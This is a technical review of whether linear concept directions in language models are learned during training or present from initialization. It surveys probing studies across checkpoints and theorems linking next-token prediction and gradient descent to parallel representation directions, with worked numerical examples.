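# Linear decodability across training checkpoints: are concept directions learned or inherited?

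## Linear probes, training checkpoints and the question of what training adds

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. To make each prediction, it computes long vectors of numbers. Researchers can often recover properties of the text from these vectors using only a weighted sum, such as whether a noun is plural, which part of speech a word has, or whether a review is favourable. A classifier that does this is called a linear probe. When a probe succeeds, training may have arranged the vectors so that the property lies along a direction in them, or the property may have been readable from the start, since even a network with random weights carries its input forward in some form. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training. Researchers can run the same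 probe on the random starting weights and on every later checkpoint to see whether and when its score rises.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector stored as that token's row in an embedding matrix. A stack of layers revises the vector at every position, and attention within each layer brings in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The models in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) have hidden states ranging from 512 numbers in a six-layer model to 5,120 in a 36-layer model.

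The hidden state h at the last position, after the last layer, determines the prediction, as Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. A second matrix, the unembedding, holds one vector u for each vocabulary entry v. It gives every entry a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

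z(v) = u(v) · h

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), summed over all entries w

The log-odds of two candidate tokens, ln(p(a)/p(b)), then equal the difference of their logits, z(a) − z(b). The training loss at each position is the next-token cross-entropy, −ln p(correct token). Each training step averages this loss over a batch of text and slightly adjusts every weight, including those in both matrices, in the direction that lowers it.

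A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V entries has a loss of ln V. This is about 10.4 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for Amber, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 presented in *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), and 10.8 for a vocabulary of around 50,000, roughly the size of Pythia's. An untrained model should start near this value, and any improvement from there is due to learning. But we can infer little about the hidden states from the loss alone. Li and colleagues followed OLMo and Pythia models through training and found that the loss fell almost steadily while the geometry of the hidden states contracted, spread out and contracted again.

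### Training and scoring a probe

Take the opening "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the subject is plural. To find out whether a hidden state carries the number of the subject, a researcher collects a few thousand openings of this type, half of them with singular subjects, and runs them through the model. For each opening the researcher stores the hidden state at the last word, "cabinet", together with a label, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The probe is a logistic regression:

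p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Fitting adjusts only w and b, a total of 513 numbers for a 512-dimensional hidden state, and leaves the language model frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on openings that were not used for fitting. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the margin above it is a measure of linear decodability. With more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector per class, and researchers often report F1, which combines precision and recall, so that common classes do not dominate the score.

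The concept direction is the direction in which the hidden state moves when "keys" becomes "key" and all else stays the same. The vector w is also a direction in the space of hidden states, but it can differ from the concept direction when other properties vary along with grammatical number.

The position a probe reads from affects how its success can be interpreted. At "keys", the word itself is plural, so a probe could succeed by memorizing a list of plural nouns. At "cabinet", which is singular, the information that the subject is plural has to come from an earlier position. Much of the dispute over probing concerns this kind of memorization, and researchers have devised controls for it, such as a task that assigns each word a random label.

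### The public checkpoints

Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues built for research on training, remains the most useful model suite for studying where concept directions come from. Its models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were all trained on the Pile, an English text collection, with the data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: step 0 (the random initialization), the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens.

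| Pythia step | Tokens processed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Eleven of the 154 copies therefore fall within the first 0.4% of training. Unfortunately, there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, around where a good deal seems to begin. Biderman and colleagues also kept Pythia's embedding and unembedding matrices separate to help interpretability research. In models that use one matrix for both, the pressure to predict the next token acts directly on the vectors that represent the input. In Pythia, researchers can track how each matrix develops separately.

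The original suite has only one training run per size, so a pattern in it could be due to the random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each run used a different seed, which set both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Training mostly followed the same course across seeds. The exceptions were two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, in which the loss spiked and the final accuracy was far from that of the other runs.

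Newer suites cover larger models and far more text, but they have fewer early checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and states that all intermediate checkpoints are public. However, researchers who looked for the very early ones in 2026 did not find them. For a 1-billion-parameter model of the previous generation, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* supplies extra early checkpoints from a rerun that starts at the official step 0. The rerun's results may differ slightly from those of the original run because large-scale training is not fully deterministic.

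LLM360's Amber has 360 checkpoints over 1.26 trillion tokens, or one every 3.5 billion, so its first interval is as long as Pythia's first 1,700 steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) draws on OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia and samples them roughly every 20 billion tokens. That spacing is reasonable for skills that emerge late, but Pythia's first 10,000 steps would fall between two consecutive samples.

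### The first studies across training

Before these suites existed, researchers probed across training using models they trained themselves. For *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, on English Wikipedia for 50 passes over the data. After each pass, they fitted classifiers to its hidden states. These classifiers had one nonlinear layer, so they were not strictly linear probes. Their scores stayed nearly flat, although the model's loss and hidden states changed substantially. Saphra and Lopez concluded that such classifiers are unsuited to studying learning, probably because they memorize which label goes with which word.

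They instead used a correlation method, SVCCA. They trained separate networks to predict tags such as part of speech, then measured how strongly the language model's hidden states correlated with each tagger's. By this measure, the language model learned part of speech early in training and the topic of the article late.

The first measurement came after a full pass over about 227 million tokens, by which time the model could have learned a great deal. Without a score at step 0, we can't tell from the flat curve whether the information was there from the beginning or the model learned it before that first measurement.

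In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) applied the approach to ALBERT, a transformer that fills in masked words using the context on both sides. They trained it for a million steps and ran linear probes on it along the way. Scores for part of speech and phrase structure rose steeply in the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Scores for the two semantic tasks, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (who did what to whom), followed much the same course, so Chiang and colleagues saw no sign that the model learns syntax before meaning. However, ALBERT learned to reconstruct function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, with nouns and proper names near the end.

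*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest of the early studies. It retrained RoBERTa, another masked-word model, and tested about 62 checkpoints. Linear probes for linguistic properties made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to come as close to its best score, and it largely failed to learn the reasoning tasks.

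Liu and colleagues tested linguistic properties and facts differently, so this ordering needs some care. They trained probes for linguistic properties. For facts, they used fill-in-the-blank sentences and counted an answer only if the model ranked the right word above all others in its vocabulary. This measures the model's output, and a hidden state may hold information that the output does not yet reflect, so some of the lateness of facts could come from the stricter test. The stricter test probably does not explain everything, because Liu and colleagues also compared the model's scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without a probe, and subject-verb agreement appeared at least as early there as the probed properties did.

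These studies agree that part of speech becomes decodable early in training, but pinning down how early required more checkpoints from the start of training. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) used a public set of BERT models whose earliest trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, already had close to final scores on many tasks. The team therefore trained 29 earlier checkpoints and found that most of the improvement in scores occurred between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

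In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined which word forms Pythia models prefer to output, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". The probabilities of the correct forms began to rise by about 100 million training tokens, or roughly step 50, while the embeddings of the tested words began to approach their final positions only well after a billion tokens. They interpret this as morphology preceding semantics. However, the embedding measure records when a vector settles, and a vector can carry meaning while it is still moving. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also note that OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints from the period when the probabilities would first rise.

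### Three meanings of "inherited"

To call a concept direction inherited rather than learned can mean several things, and the example of the keys and the cabinet separates them.

A model with random weights may already contain the information. At step 0, every token has its own fixed, random embedding, and untrained attention blends the vectors of earlier positions into later ones. The hidden state at "cabinet" therefore contains a trace of "keys", which a probe with enough examples may learn to pick out. On untrained BERT models, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found probe scores above 60% F1 for part of speech and coreference. They suspect the probes memorized the random embeddings.

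The information may also be present in the input words, in which case no network is needed to recover it. A lookup table, for example, would correctly label "keys" as a plural noun. The score a classifier reaches from word identities alone is the lexical floor. Liu and colleagues included a similar baseline, a linear classifier on one random vector per word.

The information may instead be in the learned embeddings, before the model has processed any context. Training may have moved "keys", "lamps" and "doors" to one side of the embedding space, so the distinction is already present in the input to later layers. This structure is learned, and only the later layers inherit it. Liu and colleagues also had a baseline for this case, which used GloVe, a set of static embeddings (one fixed vector per word, computed from corpus statistics).

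Testing the probe on nouns missing from its training examples helps to tell these cases apart. If "lamps" was missing, a learned embedding can still indicate that it is plural, but a random vector cannot unless the tokenizer splits off a shared ending.

Even when training creates a direction, the starting weights may influence which way it points. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the subspaces their probes found in different runs. The subspaces were about 60 degrees apart when runs shared an initialization but used slightly different data, and more than 80 degrees apart, close to the maximum of 90, when runs used different seeds. The probes read the property about equally well whatever the seed.

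There are three competing explanations of linear decodability, and more than one could hold in the same model for different concepts. The first is that next-token prediction creates the directions, because a softmax makes the log-odds of any two tokens a linear function of the final hidden state, so training favours states that encode the distinctions needed for prediction linearly. The second is that an untrained network already makes many concepts decodable, and that much of a probe's score on a trained model reflects the architecture, the input and the fitting of the probe. The third is that word co-occurrence is enough to place words in a space where a linear classifier can read the concept, and that embeddings hold this information without any processing of context.

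## The case that next-token prediction creates concept directions

After "The keys to the cabinet", the log-odds of "are" against "is" are a linear function of the final hidden state h, because the sum in the softmax cancels from the ratio:

ln(p(are) / p(is)) = (u(are) − u(is)) · h

The log-odds of "are" over "is" have the form of a linear probe with weights u(are) − u(is), the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. With logits of 6.1 for "are" and 4.7 for "is", for example, the log-odds are 1.4 and "are" is about four times as probable as "is". If a model gives the correct verb the higher probability for 95% of subjects, this probe sorts hidden states into singular and plural with 95% accuracy, and the best possible linear probe does at least as well. A concept that determines the choice between two tokens must therefore be linearly decodable from the last layer of any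 model that predicts those tokens well.

The equation holds even at step 0, before any training, when random weights make the log-odds unrelated to grammatical number. Training then brings the log-odds into line with the text. The equation also concerns only one pair of tokens. "Have" and "has" could use a different direction from "are" and "is", but a concept direction is supposed to serve every pair that differs in the concept. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token training produces such shared directions.

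### Text generated from hidden concepts

Their argument starts from a simplified model of how text is generated. The text depends on m underlying concepts, each with the value 0 or 1, such as royal or not and male or female. Each combination of values has its own token (the map from concepts to tokens is injective), so you can read the value of every concept from the token. For example, "king" stands for royal and male, and "woman" for not royal and female.

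A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. With m binary concepts, there are 2^m tokens, and 3^m contexts because a context can also leave a concept open. The probability of the next token is the probability of its values for the open concepts, given the fixed ones. Concepts may depend on one another, and a graph records which ones are directly linked.

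The learner in this model stores one vector h for each context and one vector u for each token, and it predicts the next token with a softmax over their dot products. It has no layers or attention, so any linear structure must come from the training objective and the way gradient descent minimizes it. Without them, the theory also cannot describe how a network computes h from a sentence.

The one-to-one map between concepts and tokens is a strong assumption. "Big" and "large" mean nearly the same thing, and a speaker's tone may not show in any single word. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, dropped the assumption, allowing several combinations of concepts to produce the same text. They derived an approximate formula for the final hidden state:

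h ≈ A · [ln p(c | context), for every combination c] + b

Here A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The approximation improves as the text determines the concepts more completely. It requires token vectors that span the whole space and a set of reference tokens that differ very little in what they imply about the concepts. If the approximation holds, a linear classifier can separate two contexts that differ in a single concept.

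Liu and colleagues tested this on fully trained models, including some from the Pythia and LLaMA families, with 27 concepts such as singular and plural. Each concept's direction lined up with the weights of a classifier for that concept, and much less with the weights of classifiers for other concepts. We don't think this is very strong evidence, because the directions and the classifiers came from the same word pairs, and any vectors that separate those pairs are likely to agree to some extent.

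### Why equal odds make differences parallel

The best-known example of a concept direction is gender. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". To see how a softmax can force this, suppose a trained model gives the following probabilities, with the remainder going to other words.

| Context | king | queen | man | woman |
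|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ruler of the land was a" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "The person at the door was a" | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The royal words are far more probable in the first context, but the odds of the male word against the female one are 1.5 everywhere, which gives log-odds of 0.405. Let the hidden states be (2, 1, 0) for the first context and (1, 2, 0) for the second, and write (x, y, s) for u(king) − u(queen). The softmax then requires that

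2x + y = 0.405

x + 2y = 0.405

The only solution is x = y = 0.135. The difference u(man) − u(woman) has to satisfy the same two equations, so it has the same first two coordinates.

The result fails if the odds differ between the pairs. If the person at the door is instead a man or a woman with equal probability, 0.35 each, and everything else is unchanged, the log-odds of "man" against "woman" are 0.405 in the first context and 0 in the second. The first two coordinates of u(man) − u(woman) then become 0.27 and −0.135, and in those two coordinates its cosine similarity with u(king) − u(queen) drops from 1 to 0.32.

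Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues is the general version. If the log-odds of male against female are the same constant for every pair of words that differ only in gender, in every context that leaves gender open, then every pair's difference vector has the same dot product with all of those context vectors. These dot products determine a difference vector's projection onto the space that the context vectors span, so all the projections are equal and therefore parallel.

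The theorem does not constrain directions outside that space. In the example, both contexts have a zero in the third coordinate, so s can take any value. If s is 0.5 for the royal pair and −0.5 for the other, the full vectors have a cosine of −0.75, even though their projections are the same. Contexts that fix gender, such as "She became the", could constrain the third coordinate, but the theorem excludes them because in this model they give one of the two words zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

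The condition on the odds is hard to meet. It holds naturally when the concepts are independent, but gender in real text is linked to occupation, period and many other concepts. For linked concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result. If a concept has k direct neighbours in the graph, and the model has learned the right log-odds for each setting of those neighbours, the projected differences lie in a space of at most 2^k dimensions. With three neighbours, the differences could span up to eight dimensions rather than lie along a single direction.

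The argument also has a gap even when the concepts are independent. In a context that fixes royalty, "man" and "woman" both have zero probability in the data, so the odds between them are undefined. The theorem requires the trained model to give the usual odds there, but fitting the data does not ensure this. The table above avoids the problem by giving every word some probability in both contexts, which is closer to real language.

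In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result without assuming hidden concepts. They show that the difference vectors of two token pairs are parallel, within the subspace that affects the predictions, if and only if the pairs' log-odds are proportional, with the same ratio in every context. The log-odds themselves can change from one context to the next. The result doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it would apply even to pairs of random strings.

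Parallel directions are therefore a geometric description of a regularity in the model's predictions. If context changes the odds of "king" against "queen" in the same way as the odds of "man" against "woman", and the model has learned this, the two directions must be parallel in the dimensions that affect its predictions. The theorems don't establish whether English text has such regularities, how training reaches the right predictions, or how long that takes.

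### What gradient descent adds

In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues found nearly parallel differences even when the concepts were linked at random and there was no reason to expect the equal-odds condition to hold. This led them to a second cause, the zero probabilities that Theorem 3 does not cover.

Consider two contexts that fix gender and nothing else, one to male and one to female, with hidden states h(male) and h(female). In their model, "queen" has zero probability after the first and "king" after the second. Write δ for u(king) − u(queen). A softmax can only approach a probability of zero, so training keeps pushing δ · h(male) up and δ · h(female) down. This amounts to binary classification, with δ as the classifier and the two hidden states as the examples. The loss is

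exp(−δ · h(male)) + exp(δ · h(female))

The pair "man" and "woman" has its own difference δ, but the two examples are the same. An earlier result on gradient descent shows that, with this kind of loss, a linear classifier turns towards the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest example as far as possible from the boundary. That direction depends on the examples, not on the classifier's starting point, so all the differences end up pointing the same way (Theorem 4).

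We can follow this in two dimensions. We fix h(male) = (2, 1) and h(female) = (−2, 1). The royal difference starts at (0, 1) and the other at (0, −1), so they point in opposite directions. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives these values.

| First coordinate of both differences | Loss per pair | Cosine between the two differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
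| 2 | 0.040 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.997 |

By the second row, both pairs already classify the two contexts correctly and the loss has fallen by nearly 90%, but the differences are about 67 degrees apart. Most of the remaining alignment happens while the loss is small. In this example at least, the concept is perfectly decodable well before it has a shared direction.

Theorem 5 covers the case where the context vectors are trained too. An example with one token difference v, one context difference w and the loss exp(−v · w) shows why the two align. Each step of gradient descent adds a little of w to v and a little of v to w. Their sum keeps its direction and grows without limit, while their difference shrinks, so both turn towards the sum. Jiang and colleagues extend this to many token pairs and prove that all the token differences become parallel to one another and to h(male) − h(female).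 The direction in the unembedding is then also a direction in the hidden states, where a probe can detect it.

Both theorems cover only a small part of next-token training, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They involve one concept, two contexts, and a loss that includes only the impossible tokens. Theorem 5 also requires all the vectors to start out orthogonal, with equal lengths among the context vectors and equal lengths among the token vectors. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly meet this requirement, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that it is unnecessary. But in an untrained transformer, the hidden states of two sentences that share most of their words are probably far from orthogonal, so the requirement fits the token vectors better than the context vectors.

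Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, connects the log-odds and the zero probabilities in one result. He holds the context vectors fixed and trains only the unembedding. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the training text may contain "doctor" and "lawyer" at different frequencies, but never "run". If the vectors have enough dimensions, gradient descent fits the log-odds among the tokens that occur. For the tokens that never occur, the weights keep growing in a maximum-margin direction, and the loss approaches its minimum without reaching it.

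Real text has many zeros of this kind, because most tokens never follow a given context in a finite corpus. Long contexts rarely repeat, so each usually has just one continuation in the corpus. A network therefore has to estimate the odds by generalizing across similar contexts, and the theory cannot explain how it does this because it treats context vectors as fixed. The perfect alignment in these theorems is also a limit. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) note in *How are linear representations learned?* that networks seldom reach it in practice and can move away from it during training.

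### Simulations and a finished language model

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated data from random graphs of three to seven concepts. They hid some values in each example and trained the lookup-table model to predict the full combination. With seven concepts, there are 128 tokens and 2,187 contexts. They then measured the average cosine among the token differences for the same concept, among the context differences, and between the token and context differences.

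| Simulation | Among token differences | Among context differences | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7 concepts, Adam optimizer | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

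The last two rows are probably the most relevant to language, where many combinations of concepts have no word. In these rows, the token differences stay close to parallel, but the context differences, which matter more for a probe on hidden states, align much less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger models may not have trained long enough, or that the missing combinations create new zero probabilities that change the vectors' directions.

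The paper also tracks ten runs with seven concepts over the course of training, and the cosines rose rapidly as the loss fell. This is its closest equivalent to a checkpoint study. It shows that next-token-style training can create shared directions from random vectors, even without a network architecture. But the data came from the same model that the theory assumes, so the simulation cannot show that real text has the same structure.

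The experiments on real text used LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The first test measured how the final hidden state changes when a sentence switches from French to Spanish, and compared that change with the token differences for 27 concepts. The change was most similar to the token differences for French–Spanish and other language pairs, and had low similarity to those for unrelated concepts. The second test used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "so weak" and "so heavy". The change in context had an average cosine similarity of 0.042 with the token difference of its own pair and 0.011 with those of other pairs. The highest value for any matching pair was 0.161.

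These values are far below the 0.97 to 0.99 of the basic simulations. The hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. The matching pairs are therefore only slightly better aligned than chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of natural language and point out that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. Both explanations are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that the simple model describes a large one.

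Jiang and colleagues also found that the token differences for unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly orthogonal, as another of their theorems predicts. We give this result little weight because even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

The more important limitation for our question is that Jiang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 only after training, with no earlier checkpoints or untrained copy for comparison. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether the alignment grew as the loss fell, or how much of it was there at the start.

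### From the output layer to the middle layers

All of these theorems concern the hidden state after the last layer. Most probing studies use earlier layers, where Lee and colleagues point out that the clearest linear structure tends to appear. For example, in a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, a linear probe at the fourth layer identified whose piece was on each square with 99% accuracy. In a study of properties such as hallucination and refusal, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Several of the best-documented non-linear representations, such as spirals for numbers, are clearest at the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem and warn against using the last-layer theorems to justify claims about middle layers.

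There is an informal way to extend the argument. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, so the final state is the middle state plus everything that later layers add. Setting aside the normalization before the output, the log-odds of two tokens become

(u(a) − u(b)) · h(middle) + (u(a) − u(b)) · (later additions)

A direction that an early layer writes can pass directly to the output, and training will reinforce it if it improves the predictions. But the loss depends only on the sum of what all the layers write. A middle layer could encode a concept non-linearly and later layers could convert it, with equally good predictions.

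Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute linear structure to the architecture instead. Attention moves information between positions through a fixed matrix, which they treat as a linear interface like the unembedding. They prove that any feature read through a linear interface must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. This is because a readout with weights w gives the same value in two contexts only if the difference between their hidden states is perpendicular to w.

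This would cover the middle layers, but the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It applies to "communicable" features, which by definition a linear function can recover. It therefore describes what follows from linear decodability without explaining why features become linearly decodable. The matrices are also present at step 0, so we cannot predict from the architecture alone when a concept direction will form.

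Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the unembedding with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing. With some random seeds, the representations of the numbers formed a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs too.

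With an ordinary unembedding, such a gap could not arise at the last layer, because an unembedding with 95% accuracy is itself a linear classifier with 95% accuracy. The experiment therefore supports the softmax explanation where its theorems apply. A network can predict well without making the answer linearly decodable, unless a linear readout requires it. The result gives less reason to expect linear representations in the middle layers of an ordinary transformer, because those layers also feed into non-linear computation and the linear readout at the end does not force them to be linear.

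Saurez and colleagues also tested models that had already been trained. They took the vectors for country names such as "France" from individual attention heads and used them, without further training, to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With five countries to choose from, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The best head in LLaMA3-8B classified 83% of descriptions correctly, and the best head in the much smaller GPT2-Small classified 38% correctly. Picking the best of many heads inflates these figures. Still, the result for the larger model suggests that names and descriptions share directions well before the output, though it does not show how those directions arose. Saurez and colleagues add that the theorem may not apply to features that work through non-linear steps, such as the computation that decides where attention goes.

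We think the case is strong at the last layer for concepts that affect the next token. For middle layers it is plausible but unproven.

### What this view predicts for checkpoints

None of these papers derives predictions for the checkpoints of a real language model. We inferred the predictions below from the theorems, and some are firmer than others.

At step 0, a probe's score is the untrained baseline by definition, so there is no gain to explain. The token vectors are still random at that point, so the softmax view predicts that the king–queen and man–woman differences will be no more parallel than chance allows. Their cosine should typically be within about 0.04 of zero in the Pythia models with the smallest hidden states, and within about 0.014 in those with the largest. Clear parallelism in the unembedding at step 0 would count heavily against the view. A high probe score at step 0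 would not contradict the theorems, but it would leave less for them to explain.

After that, decodability should rise as the loss falls on the tokens that depend on the concept. The average loss is a poor guide to this because the change can be very small. If a model cannot tell singular from plural subjects and gives "is" and "are" equal odds, learning the distinction lowers the loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each such choice. If the choice comes up once in a hundred tokens, the average loss falls by at most 0.007 nats, which is easy to miss on a curve that starts near 10.8. A better test compares the accuracy of a probe for number with the loss on verbs that must agree with their subjects, and the accuracy of a probe for gender with the loss on words such as "he" and "she".

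Some properties never affect the next token, such as whether the first word of a document has an even number of letters. Predicting tokens through the softmax does not require a direction for these properties, so training should not raise their probe scores above the untrained baseline. If their scores rose along with those for number and gender, the cause would have to be more general than learning to predict tokens that depend on number and gender.

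The alignment between hidden states and the unembedding should also grow. Researchers could measure it at each checkpoint by taking the cosine between the change in the final hidden state when a subject goes from singular to plural and the difference between the unembedding vectors for "are" and "is". Theorem 5 implies that this cosine rises towards 1, though the results for LLaMA-2 suggest that it may level off far below that. The two-dimensional example suggests that parallelism will keep growing after probe accuracy has levelled off, so a study that records only accuracy could miss much of the process.

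The firmest prediction follows from the log-odds equation alone. At every checkpoint, the best linear probe on the final hidden state must do at least as well as the model's own choice between the two tokens, because the unembedding is one of the classifiers the probe could have found. A trained probe should therefore do worse than the model's output only if it has too little data to fit well. The output can lag behind the probe. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states in Pythia encode subject number before the model's own unembedding expresses it.

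We can say much less about the middle layers. If the pressure for linear structure comes only from the unembedding, concept directions should appear in the last layer first during training, or at least no later than in other layers. A direction that formed in a middle layer well before it formed in the last layer would need another explanation, such as later layers or later positions using it.

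## When theories of learning dynamics say the directions should form

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues describe the vectors after unlimited training. To interpret checkpoints, we also need to know where parallelism starts and whether it should rise steadily to its final value. Yang and colleagues worked this out exactly for a small network that learns two concepts. That network has no softmax and takes no text as input, so the theory can suggest the shape of the parallelism curve but not the training step at which a direction should form in Pythia.

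### Two concepts in a linear network

The concepts are shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Together they give four classes, with equally many examples of each. One matrix turns an input vector into a hidden state, and a second matrix, the output layer, turns the hidden state into a prediction of a target vector. There is no non-linearity between the two matrices. The loss is the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on large weights in the output layer.

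To measure the parallelism of shape, we average the hidden states of each class and subtract circles from squares within each colour:

d(red) = mean(red square) − mean(red circle)

d(blue) = mean(blue square) − mean(blue circle)

Parallelism is the cosine similarity of these two vectors. It helps to write the four averages as a sum of parts:

mean(s, c) = M + s·S + c·C + s·c·X

Here s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and M is the overall average. S is the signal mode, the effect of shape that both colours share. C is the effect of colour. X is the interaction mode, the part of the shape effect that reverses when the colour changes. The two differences are then 2(S + X) and 2(S − X). Yang and colleagues assume that S and X are perpendicular, which gives

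parallelism = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |X|² / |S|²

The inputs and targets each have their own noise ratio, ν. At ν = 0 the shape direction is the same in both colours, and at ν = 1 the shape directions for the two colours are perpendicular.

Grammar has interactions of this kind. The number of the subject changes a present-tense verb ("walks", "walk") but usually not a past-tense one ("walked"), so the effect of number on the next word depends on tense. The theory does not fully fit this example. If S and X are perpendicular, d(red) and d(blue) must be equally long, but the effect of number is large in the present tense and close to zero in the past.

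### Parallelism and probe transfer

Suppose a probe learns shape from red examples only, with d(red) as its weights, and we test it on blue examples. Yang and colleagues show that its error rate is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α · |d(blue)| / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the parallelism and σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction. The formula assumes that this spread is roughly normal and that the threshold lies halfway between the two blue averages.

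If |d(blue)| / 2σ is 2, the transferred probe's error is 2.3% at a parallelism of 1, 10% at 0.63, 25% at 0.33 and 50% at 0. If the parallelism is negative, the transferred probe does worse than guessing. But a probe trained and tested on blue examples would have an error of about 2.3% in all these cases, provided the spread is the same in all directions. Ordinary probe accuracy can therefore be high and constant while a shared direction forms or disappears.

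The gap between the two measures is large in at least one real model. Yang and colleagues tested 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, in Gemma 4 E2B, a fully trained language model from Google. In the last layer, the difference vectors for two word pairs of the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.21. Probes trained on half of the pairs still identified the language of the remaining words with 94% accuracy. These cosines compare single word pairs rather than class averages, so quirks of individual words lower them.

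### How parallelism grows

Each mode has a strength a in the hidden layer, proportional to its squared length. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the strength changes as

da/dt = r · a / (1 + a)²

The rate r is proportional to the mode's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets, so a mode that is missing from either one never grows. While a is small, it grows exponentially. When a is large, it grows only with the square root of time. The equation for parallelism follows from those for S and X:

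dα/dt = k · (1 − α²) · (1 − ν(inputs) · ν(effective))

ν(effective) = ν(targets) · ((1 + a(S)) / (1 + a(X)))²

The factor k is positive, so parallelism rises while the product of the two noise ratios is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. In the limit of long training, it settles at

α(final) = (1 − √(ν(inputs) · ν(targets))) / (1 + √(ν(inputs) · ν(targets)))

If the noise ratio is 0.5 in the inputs and 0.1 in the targets, the raw inputs have a parallelism of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and the targets have 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. A random first layer with many dimensions roughly preserves the angles between its inputs, so the hidden states start at about 0.33. The square root of 0.5 × 0.1 is 0.224, so they end training at 0.776/1.224, or 0.63.

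We calculated the path between these two values from the equations, starting the signal at a strength of 0.01 and the interaction at 0.005. One unit of time is how long the signal would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at its initial rate.

| Time | Signal strength | Interaction strength | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.0053 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0064 | 0.97 |
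| 19 | 3.5 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 42.6 | 7.5 | 0.70 |
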